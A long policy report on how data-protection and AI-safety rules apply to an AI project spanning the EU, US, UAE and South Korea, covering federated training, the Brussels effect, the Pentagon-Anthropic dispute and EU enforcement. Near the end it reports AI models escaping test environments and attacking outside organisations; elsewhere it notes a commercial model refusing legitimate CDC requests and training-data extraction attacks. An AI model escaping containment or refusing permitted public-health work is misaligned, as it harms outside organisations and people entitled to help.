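Totals and averages can reveal facts about one person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft published in July 2026, gives the example of a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. If another report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, the sixth earns €70,000. A hospital can reveal a patient's data in the same way if it reports the same statistic before and after the patient joins a study.

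Revealing that someone is in a dataset can harm them, for instance if everyone in it has HIV. In 2008 geneticists showed that they could tell from published averages whether a person's DNA was in a study, provided they already had that person's DNA. NIH then removed such averages from public view. The Global Alliance's "beacons" had a similar weakness. A beacon answers only yes or no when a scientist asks whether anyone in a database has a certain genetic variant. In 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante calculated that 5,000 questions could show whether a given person was in a beacon of 1,000 people.

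Patients' genetic data is harder to keep anonymous because relatives share much of their DNA. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, notes that keeping a dataset from a patient's relatives doesn't stop someone else from using the relatives' DNA to identify the patient.

The updates that hospitals send while training a neural network can leak even more. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed training pictures from such updates. The attack works best on updates based on a few pictures and is harder when each update averages over many.

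Hospitals can withhold small counts or hide their individual contributions. If one hospital adds a secret number to its result and another subtracts the same number, the coordinator sees the correct total but neither hospital's own figure. The total can still reveal private information, so some projects also add random noise. With one common setting, the noise changes a count by about two people on average. That hardly matters for 2,000 patients with diabetes, but it could make a count of four patients useless for studying a rare disease, where researchers most need to combine data from different countries.

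Federated analysis helps with the GDPR only if the results are anonymous. If a Finnish hospital's results could still identify a patient, sending them to Maryland is subject to the same rules as any other transfer of personal data. The academies warned in 2021 that privacy technology does not get around the GDPR's requirements.

Under the EDPB's draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. Results might be anonymous for an American institute that has no other information about the patients, but not for the hospital that has the key linking results to patients. But they count as personal data for the institute too if it is likely to pass the results on to someone who could identify a patient, or if it works only on the hospital's behalf.

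### Training AI on records that stay in place

Suppose the invented company wants to improve its model with patient records from a Spanish hospital. If the company joins the Data Privacy Framework, the hospital can rely on it to send the records to California. The Framework doesn't cover the data centre in the UAE, so the company would need a contract requiring the centre's operator to protect the records to the same standard.

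Alternatively, the company could send a copy of its model to Spain, train it there and bring back only the changes. The same method also lets developers spread one training run over several countries. It suits the last stage of training, when a developer adds specialised data that the owner won't release. It helps much less with the first stage, which relies largely on text that developers can collect from the internet anywhere.

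Sending an advanced AI model to hospitals for training also creates problems that an ordinary federated study doesn't have. A medical consortium can send its program to anyone, but an advanced model is valuable and possibly dangerous, and it may be easier to steal from a hospital than from a specialised data centre. The company's staff also couldn't read the hospitals' records, so they might not notice errors or text planted to manipulate the model.

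The records would stay in Spain, but the trained model would leave. Whether that counts as a transfer depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB said in an earlier opinion on AI models that regulators must judge this case by case. Models can memorise people's details. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one person's name, address and phone number.

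To test whether a model holds information about a patient, the board's draft proposes training it once with her record and once without it, then asking both versions about her. If only the version trained with her record reveals her diagnosis, the model holds information about her. If both predict possible heart disease because she is 80, they are applying a general pattern that does not depend on her record.

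Repeating a training run of 3×10^26 operations for each patient is not feasible, but repeating a short final stage for a sample of patients may be. Another check, which takes less computing, is to add invented patients to the training data and see whether the model repeats their details. A model that passes could still fail against a stronger attack, so the company would have to test again as attack methods improve. The EDPB expects that AI agents will let attackers carry out such attacks with fewer resources.

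If the model fails, sending it from Spain to California is a transfer of personal data. Releasing it for download would be worse, because anyone could attack it without the company's filters, and the company could not recall the copies.

The US Justice Department's rule leads to a similar result. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. The chatbot can reproduce those records, and the subsidiary knowingly sells its parent company access to it. The rule treats the sale as a forbidden way of handing over the data, even though the records never left the United States.

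## Should an AI developer follow the strictest rules everywhere?

An AI developer has good reason to follow the strictest training and security rules everywhere, because it has only one model to train and protect. It has much less reason to apply the strictest rules on content filters, features and release dates everywhere, because it can vary these by country. Sometimes two governments want opposite things, so no single policy can satisfy both.

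### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply one region's rule worldwide even though other countries don't require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because EU rules on privacy, product safety and online hate speech have spread this way. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives the example of Apple and Google, which adopted the standards of the EU's data protection law globally. The term also covers the copying of EU law by other governments.

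The effect depends on a market too valuable to leave and on the cost of making a separate version for it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the choice that a company then faces. In simplified form, let E be its profit from selling in the EU before it pays for the rule, and c the cost of meeting the rule there. L is what it loses elsewhere by applying the rule worldwide, and D is the cost of building and running a second version. Compared with staying out of the EU, the company gains:

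- E − c − L if it applies the rule everywhere
- E − c − D if it makes two versions

It therefore applies the rule everywhere only if L is smaller than D and E is larger than c + L. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | E | c | L | D | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | 300 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | Two versions |
| Leave certain data out of training | 300 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | One version everywhere |
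| Remove an ability that many customers want | 300 | 20 | 400 | 1,000 | Leave the EU |

### What a developer can split by region

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions separate a "fork". An early fork, in the training data or the training itself, is expensive because the developer has to train twice. A late fork can be a software setting. In 2019, for instance, Tesla used an update to reduce what its Autopilot driving system could do only in Europe.

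Risk assessment during training is hard to vary by country, because the hypothetical company trains its model once and either looks for dangerous abilities during that run or doesn't. Applying the assessment worldwide also has little downside, since customers in Seoul lose nothing when the company tests the model more thoroughly to meet EU rules.

Security for the model's weights is also hard to vary by country. If the company guarded its copy in the UAE less closely than its copy in Europe, a thief who took the UAE copy would still have the whole model.

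Content filters, features and release dates are much easier to vary by country. The company can usually tell where a customer is from an IP or billing address, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect regulators to accept a good-faith effort. Incident reports are even easier, since the company can send each one to the authorities that require it.

Some compliance costs grow with the number of customers, which makes it less attractive to apply a strict rule worldwide. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report cited by Siegmann and Anderljung. A rule requiring human review of a chatbot's answers would be similarly expensive to extend to every country.

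### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

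Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and criticized the rest for "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The technology news site TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not listed.

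A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

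Signing the EU's code shows that a company accepts its terms for the models it sells there, not that it applies them worldwide. But some of the code's measures would be hard to confine to Europe. One requires signatories to decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. A company can decide on release separately in each country, but it makes a single decision about whether to develop the model.

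### One safety framework or several

Large developers mostly publish one safety framework for the whole company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compares the EU code with one framework each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The dates suggest that this pattern has other causes than the Brussels effect, though it resembles it. OpenAI's version is from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, both before the final code. Developers had also promised such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Drafts of the code had circulated since late 2024, so the EU may still have had some influence.

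State laws have since led at least one developer, Anthropic, to publish a separate compliance document. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", a phrase that could cover the EU and New York but doesn't name them. Anthropic keeps a voluntary policy for what it considers best practice. Using one compliance document for several jurisdictions would save work, but separating it from the voluntary policy also lets a company promise regulators less than it promises the public.

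Few governments are copying the AI Act. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that Peru already had AI laws modelled on the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum expects the Act's influence abroad to be limited, partly because it sets out procedures but leaves much of their content open. This limited influence matters less for a developer's own practice, since a company can adopt a procedure worldwide even if no other government requires it.

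### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often kept AI products out of the EU or released them there later.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy regulators' concerns about training on users' posts |
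| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | The EU's competition rules for large platforms |

These cases confirm that companies can vary features and release dates by jurisdiction. The Llama case also shows that a developer can withhold a whole model from a jurisdiction, even if making a separate version for it would be hard. But all four products came out before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so the cases don't show how developers will respond to safety rules. Companies may also blame regulation for delays with other causes, such as a shortage of chips.

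### Duties that add up

Most of the safety duties on the hypothetical project are compatible, so the company can meet them together. It can write one long report that contains the technical documentation for the EU, the catastrophic risk assessment for California and the risk management plan for South Korea. It can also run every test that any of the three requires.

Following the strictest rules everywhere would help most during the four months of internal use, because the company would evaluate the model and reduce its risks before the EU's duties apply. It would do little for the raters in Kenya, whom these laws don't protect.

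To meet every incident-reporting deadline, a company would need to find the shortest one for each kind of incident, because no single law is strictest for all of them. Reporting within New York's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline, but California allows only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

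A faster report is also likely to contain less information. After three days, the company may know that a customer's network failed but not whether its model caused the failure. It should send California the early warning too, then send a fuller report after it investigates.

### Duties that contradict each other

Disclosure duties can conflict with secrecy laws. Suppose the company tests whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and American officials supply classified information for the test. The EU's AI Office might ask for the full results, but US law would forbid the company to hand over the classified parts. Even if the EU promised to keep them confidential, the company would need the American government's permission to share them.

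SB 53 avoids some of these conflicts by letting developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Redaction wouldn't help if a regulator needed the removed details to judge whether the model was safe.

Governments can also require different content. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes China's control of content before publication as a different kind of regulation from the EU's, not an extra layer on top of it. Laws on maps can directly contradict each other. India and China claim some of the same territory, and each prohibits publishing maps that depart from its official borders. If the invented company entered both markets, its chatbot couldn't give users in both countries the same map of that territory.

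If two countries require maps to show a border in different places, an AI company could give each country its own map, because it can change its answer by location. This would satisfy both laws, but the company would be telling people different things about the same border. A conflict over training would be much harder to resolve. If one country required developers to train on certain material and another banned any model trained on it, the company would have to train two models or leave one of the markets.

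### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may also penalise a developer for setting limits the government didn't ask for. Anthropic's terms for the US military barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused in February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

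The government's main argument is that the military can't depend on a supplier that may restrict its operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made Pentagon officials doubt that the software would keep working. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

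Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding and denied having a remote switch to turn Claude off.

Two courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while those limits were in force. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but did not accept that it could punish Anthropic for its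 views.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority considered good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

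On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

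No foreign law had required Anthropic's limits, and the AI Act excludes military uses. But if a developer's reasons for a restriction don't matter, it could hardly defend itself by saying that EU law required the restriction. The ruling covers only the military's supply chain, so the hypothetical company could still apply EU limits to its ordinary American customers. It could also offer the military separate terms, as Anthropic already did by allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The dispute was over the two uses that Anthropic refused to exempt from its limits.

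### Who gains and who pays

If a company follows the same rules everywhere, it gains nothing by moving its training to a country with weaker ones. It also needs only one engineering process, so its staff don't have to track which version goes where. A company that offers safer products only where the law requires them may also face criticism. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Nestlé, which critics accused of selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

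Competition is less of an obstacle when a few large companies adopt the same rule together, because none of them is at a disadvantage. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide.

The main political objection is that the largest market would then make the rules for everyone. Kenyans and South Koreans don't elect the European Parliament, but they would live with its choices. This objection is weak against extra safety tests, which take little away from users in Nairobi, but much stronger against rules on what a chatbot may say. Relying on one set of rules also spreads its mistakes, since a danger that the EU overlooks could go untested everywhere.

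Small developers would pay a larger share of their revenue. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 25% at one that earns $20 million. *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that mid-sized companies must either sell in fewer countries or accept legal risks, though it gives no figures. The problem is smaller for the most demanding safety duties, because the AI laws apply these only to very large models or developers.

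The strictest rule may not be the safest one either. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The California court's order records that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A filter that keeps dangerous biological information from the public can also hinder people trying to stop an outbreak. In such cases the company should vary the filter by user, with checks on who gets the looser version.

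### Leaving the market or releasing later

A developer has the strongest reason to leave a strict market when it can't easily follow the rule in that market alone, because complying then costs it money elsewhere too. In the last row of the first table, the company would lose $400 million elsewhere to keep $300 million of European profit, so it leaves Europe. A lawmaker who wants a rule to spread therefore has to keep the rule's worldwide cost below the market's value to developers.

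Leaving a market with strict rules doesn't protect the people there from every danger. If a company released its model only in the United States and South Korea, criminals in either country could still use it to attack a hospital in Spain.

Delaying a model's EU release costs a company less than leaving the EU market. The company could sell its model in the United States first and enter the EU six months later, once it had earned enough to pay for compliance. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some developers to do this. Most of the EU's duties would start only with the European release, even if millions of people elsewhere were already using the model. Competitors would soon release better models, but a developer with a long lead could still accept the delay.

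The EU could narrow this loophole by requiring any company that wants to sell a model in Europe to show that it had assessed the model and secured its weights before first releasing it anywhere. Drug regulators already set similar conditions when they refuse data from foreign trials that had no ethics review. The requirement would influence only developers that expect to sell in Europe eventually.

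## Could one lead regulator oversee an AI project for all countries?

One regulator could lead oversight of an AI project, but no government has enough access to the project's staff, computers and customers to oversee it alone. The closest working precedent is the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which lets a company that handles personal data across Europe deal mainly with one country's privacy regulator.

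### How the one-stop shop works

The lead regulator is the authority in the country where the company has its "main establishment". This is normally its central administration in the EU, or another EU office if that office decides how and why the company uses personal data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advised that a European head office counts only if it makes those decisions. A company that makes all those decisions in California has no main establishment in the EU, and any national authority can act against it.

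The lead investigates with the other authorities, as EUbusiness explains, and then sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the Board, where each country has one vote. The Board needs a two-thirds majority during the first two months and a simple majority after that. Its ruling binds the lead. In an emergency, another authority can bypass the lead and impose measures in its own territory for up to three months.

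A country that disagrees with the lead regulator in an EU drug trial can only keep the trial out of its own hospitals, whereas regulators that object under the GDPR can change the lead regulator's decision for the whole EU.

The European Data Protection Board rarely has to settle disputes over lead authorities' draft decisions. By late 2023 lead authorities had issued about 1,500 drafts, according to a European Commission report, and the Board had settled only nine disputes over them. But eight of the nine concerned Irish drafts about large technology companies, many of which have their European head offices in Dublin.

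One of these disputes began on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, when the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. Meta replied that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. In its October 2021 draft decision on Facebook, Ireland accepted this argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for giving users unclear information. Ten of the 47 authorities involved (Germany has one in each state) objected. In December 2022 the Board rejected the contract argument and told Ireland to raise the fines, which came to €390 million for the two services.

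The Board can therefore correct a lenient lead regulator, but only after that regulator has produced a draft. Meta kept using the data for more than four and a half years after the complaint. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 is meant to speed up cross-border GDPR enforcement. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*) but covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). The lead regulator will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. Ireland's regulator took about 40 months in the Facebook case. The regulation does not change how the lead regulator is chosen.

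### Italy, Ireland and AI training

Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in March 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. Italy took similar action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. When a company has no lead authority, a national authority can act within days, but the company may face a different order in every country.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data in February 2024, and Ireland's data protection authority became the lead regulator. Italy's authority kept the case about OpenAI's earlier conduct. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis, and sent the file to the Irish authority in case any breach had continued. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

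Ireland's regulator has moved faster on AI than it did on advertising. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator asked it to. In August, the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. X suspended its use of posts collected since May, and in September it agreed to make the suspension permanent.

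Meta began training in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object. Hamburg's authority considered emergency measures against Meta but decided against them, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the training. Ireland opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, and another in February 2026 into sexualised images that Grok had produced. By then the European Commission had opened its own investigation of X over such images under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One chatbot can therefore have more than one lead regulator, even inside the EU.

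### Does unlawful training taint later use?

On the day the court case against X ended, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI models. It asked, among other things, whether a model can still be used lawfully if its developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The national authorities had no common position on such questions. The Board answered about three months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which distinguishes three situations.

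Suppose the hypothetical company trained its model unlawfully on Europeans' data. If the model still contains personal data and the company offers it in Europe, authorities must judge case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful. If a French bank uses the model instead, the bank should have checked how the company built it, for example whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The check should be more thorough if the bank's use puts people at greater risk.

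In the third situation, the company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use.

This could reward a developer that trains on any data it likes and removes the personal data from the model afterwards. But the Board notes that authorities can still punish the training itself, if necessary by ordering the developer to delete the model. The developer would also have to show that nobody could plausibly extract personal data from the model, which is hard if the model is large.

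The opinion leaves the authority handling the case to make the most important judgment, which concerns a developer that trains and sells its own model. For most large American developers, that authority is still Ireland's.

### A single supervisor in the EU

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of their developers. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement, and a developer can't change its supervisor by moving its European office. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, but they can't vote to overrule it.

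The 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend the arrangement to most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The hypothetical company's chatbot would come under the AI Office as well. Exceptions include systems that police forces or financial institutions provide themselves, and safety components of critical infrastructure. The amended Act does not change the GDPR, so privacy regulators keep their powers over training data.

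Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access through an interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The amendments allow on-site inspections for the AI systems that the Office supervises, but the articles on models, which provide for access to the model, don't mention entering the developer's premises. The Commission says its first choice is to talk informally with developers.

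Two incidents tested these powers almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

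The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

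OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings. It could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

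Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That argument is stronger if the escaped models were already on sale in Europe, since the duty to manage risk covers a model's whole life, and much weaker if nobody outside the company had used them.

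The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). If the AI Office misses a danger, no other authority in the EU can enforce these duties.

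### Shopping for a sandbox

National authorities still supervise many other AI systems, such as a hiring tool that a small company builds on someone else's model. Each EU country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision, by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed this deadline by a year.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts that companies may look for the most favorable sandbox, because the Act leaves much of the design to each country and countries want to attract AI businesses. Taking part is supposed to have the same legal effect everywhere in the Union, so a company could test its hiring tool in the most relaxed country and use the result in the strictest. A participant that follows its testing plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also can't be fined under the AI Act.

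But a company gains less from a lenient sandbox than from a lenient privacy regulator. The law still applies during the test, and taking part doesn't create a presumption that the product complies. The company must show its trade secrets to officials, who can stop the test if they find a serious risk. The paper itself suggests that large companies may not bother to take part. Its prediction is plausible, but it rests mainly on experience with financial technology and predates most AI sandboxes.

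The Omnibus lets countries run a sandbox jointly, which would leave companies fewer sandboxes to choose from. It also lets the AI Office open one for the systems it supervises. The hypothetical company could then test its chatbot there, but it could not choose its supervisor.

### Who could lead outside the EU

The choice of lead matters more in a worldwide project, because no international body can overrule the lead the way the Board overruled Ireland. The table compares four candidates for the invented project. The last row gives each candidate's approximate share of the world's population, a rough guide to how much of a worldwide harm would fall on its own residents.

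| | California | US government | UAE | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Can question managers and engineers at head office | The same, anywhere in the country | Can question the data centre's operators | Can question the company mainly in writing |
| Model weights | Court order to the company | Court order to the company | On machines in its territory, but perhaps encrypted | Access to the model on request, mainly once it is on sale |
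| Data centre | No access | Conditions on chip exports | Can enter it and cut the power | Only if the UAE agrees |
| Expertise | Receives companies' reports but has no large testing body | National laboratories and classified knowledge of weapons | AI research institutes, but no regulator for AI safety | A small evaluation unit and outside experts |
| Share of world population | 0.5% | 4% | 0.1% | 5.5% |

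California has the best law for a lead regulator today, because its duties begin when a company trains a model. But the US Constitution doesn't let a state make a binding agreement with a foreign government unless Congress consents. California could share what it learns with other countries, but it couldn't promise them by treaty that it would inspect the company. Congress could also override the state's law.

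The US government has the widest access and the most relevant expertise. It can reach the company directly and the data centre through export licences. But it has no stable duty to use that access. One president introduced a reporting rule in 2023, and the next revoked it in 2025. Other governments may also hesitate to rely on a lead regulator that wants advanced models for its own military.

The UAE can stop the data centre's machines faster than any other government, but it may not be able to tell what they are computing. It also has a financial interest in keeping the data centre busy, because the state is investing in the industry.

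The EU has the least to lose from being strict, because most of the profits go to companies elsewhere. It is therefore less likely to overlook a danger, but it could also block useful models because others would bear most of the loss. Its access to the project is weakest before release.

### Does a home regulator favour its own industry?

A lead regulator that counts only its own residents will tolerate too much risk, even if it isn't corrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a training run would cost the United States $300 million and the rest of the world $100 million, and would prevent an expected harm of $1 billion spread evenly over the world's population. The pause is worthwhile for the world as a whole, because the harm prevented exceeds the total cost of $400 million. But an American regulator that counts only Americans, who would bear about 4% of the harm, sees a benefit of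 $40 million and a cost of $300 million, so it lets the run continue. It would order a pause only if the expected harm exceeded $7.5 billion, about 19 times the $400 million threshold for the world.

The real bias may be smaller, because an accident could hurt the home country most. The company's staff and many of its customers are there.

In banking, for example, European rules made Iceland mainly responsible for supervising Landsbanki, which took savings from more than 300,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands through its Icesave accounts. When the bank failed in 2008 and there wasn't enough money for everyone, Iceland protected its own people first by moving domestic deposits into a new bank and leaving the foreign ones behind. The British and Dutch governments had to compensate their own savers. The failure wasn't only a matter of favouritism, because Iceland's regulator was also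 tiny compared with the banks it supervised.

The Board repeatedly made Ireland take a harder line, but in May 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China, and no other authority objected to its draft decision. Ireland may have learned from being overruled what the other authorities would accept. If so, a home regulator can become stricter, but only when someone has the power to overrule it.

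Defenders of home regulators reply that no other regulator can inspect a training run or stop it. Suppose the hypothetical company's model starts attacking outside computers during training. Engineers in California or London could halt the run within minutes, and an American court could order the company to keep it stopped. The UAE could cut the power, but the company could resume from a saved copy elsewhere. The EU might learn of the attack only from a blog post, and its power to recall a model would be of little use because this one was never on sale.

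The reply is right about inspections and emergencies, but that doesn't mean the home regulator should decide for every country whether the model is safe enough to sell. South Korea can refuse a model at its own border, provided the home regulator passes on what its inspectors found.

The four months of internal use are the difficult case because other countries have no sale to refuse. The home regulator's decision is therefore final at the stage where its bias could do the most damage. Other governments would need to take part in the inspection, for example by sending experts to work alongside the home regulator's staff.

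They could also have a right to demand an inspection, modelled on a procedure in the amended AI Act. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. For a training run, the deadline would have to be days, because after four months the hypothetical company would already have released its model.

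## Could countries accept each other's AI safety assessments?

Countries could start accepting each other's AI test results if they agreed on how to run the tests. They have less reason to accept another country's judgment that a model is safe, because assessors still get different results from the same model. But if countries accept neither, the hypothetical company may have to repeat the same tests for dangerous abilities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea.

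### What a country could accept

| What South Korea accepts | Example | What it must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | A British finding that the model can break into a company's network | Whether that risk is acceptable |
| A laboratory's competence | Tests by any laboratory that the UK has accredited | Which tests the model needs, and what results are good enough |
| An audit | An American auditor's report that the company follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework is strict enough |
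| A decision to allow release | The EU's approval of the model | Nothing |

Drug regulators seldom go as far as the last row. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. Even that took about two decades, from the signing of an agreement in 1998 until the FDA finished checking the inspectorates of all the EU countries in 2019.

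The EU, South Korea and California all let developers release a general-purpose AI model without prior approval, so there is often no release decision for other countries to accept. If the EU's AI Office hasn't objected to a model, that may be because the office hasn't examined it.

### What the law allows

Under the EU's AI Act, a body from outside the EU can do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that checks high-risk AI systems before sale, if its home country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance" (European Commission, *Article 39*). Recital 127, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links this to the EU's commitments under world trade rules, which favour mutual recognition of such checks.

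If the EU and South Korea made an agreement of this kind, a Korean maker of medical scanners could have its AI assessed in Seoul. The agreement wouldn't help the developer of a general-purpose model, because these models don't need a notified body's certificate. The AI Office could still treat a foreign test of the model as evidence, but it has no duty to accept the result.

California's SB 53 offers a narrower route, which covers only federal rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The state's emergency services office may designate such rules if they are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking the state's law. A report to the AI Office in Brussels would therefore not replace one to California.

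Other governments could use the yearly independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Otherwise, each might send its own auditors to ask the company mostly the same questions. But those audits will check compliance with Illinois law, so South Korea would still have to check whatever its own law adds.

### How far joint tests have differed

Government institutes from several countries have jointly tested AI models since 2024. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK coordinates the network, according to the British press release on the name change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

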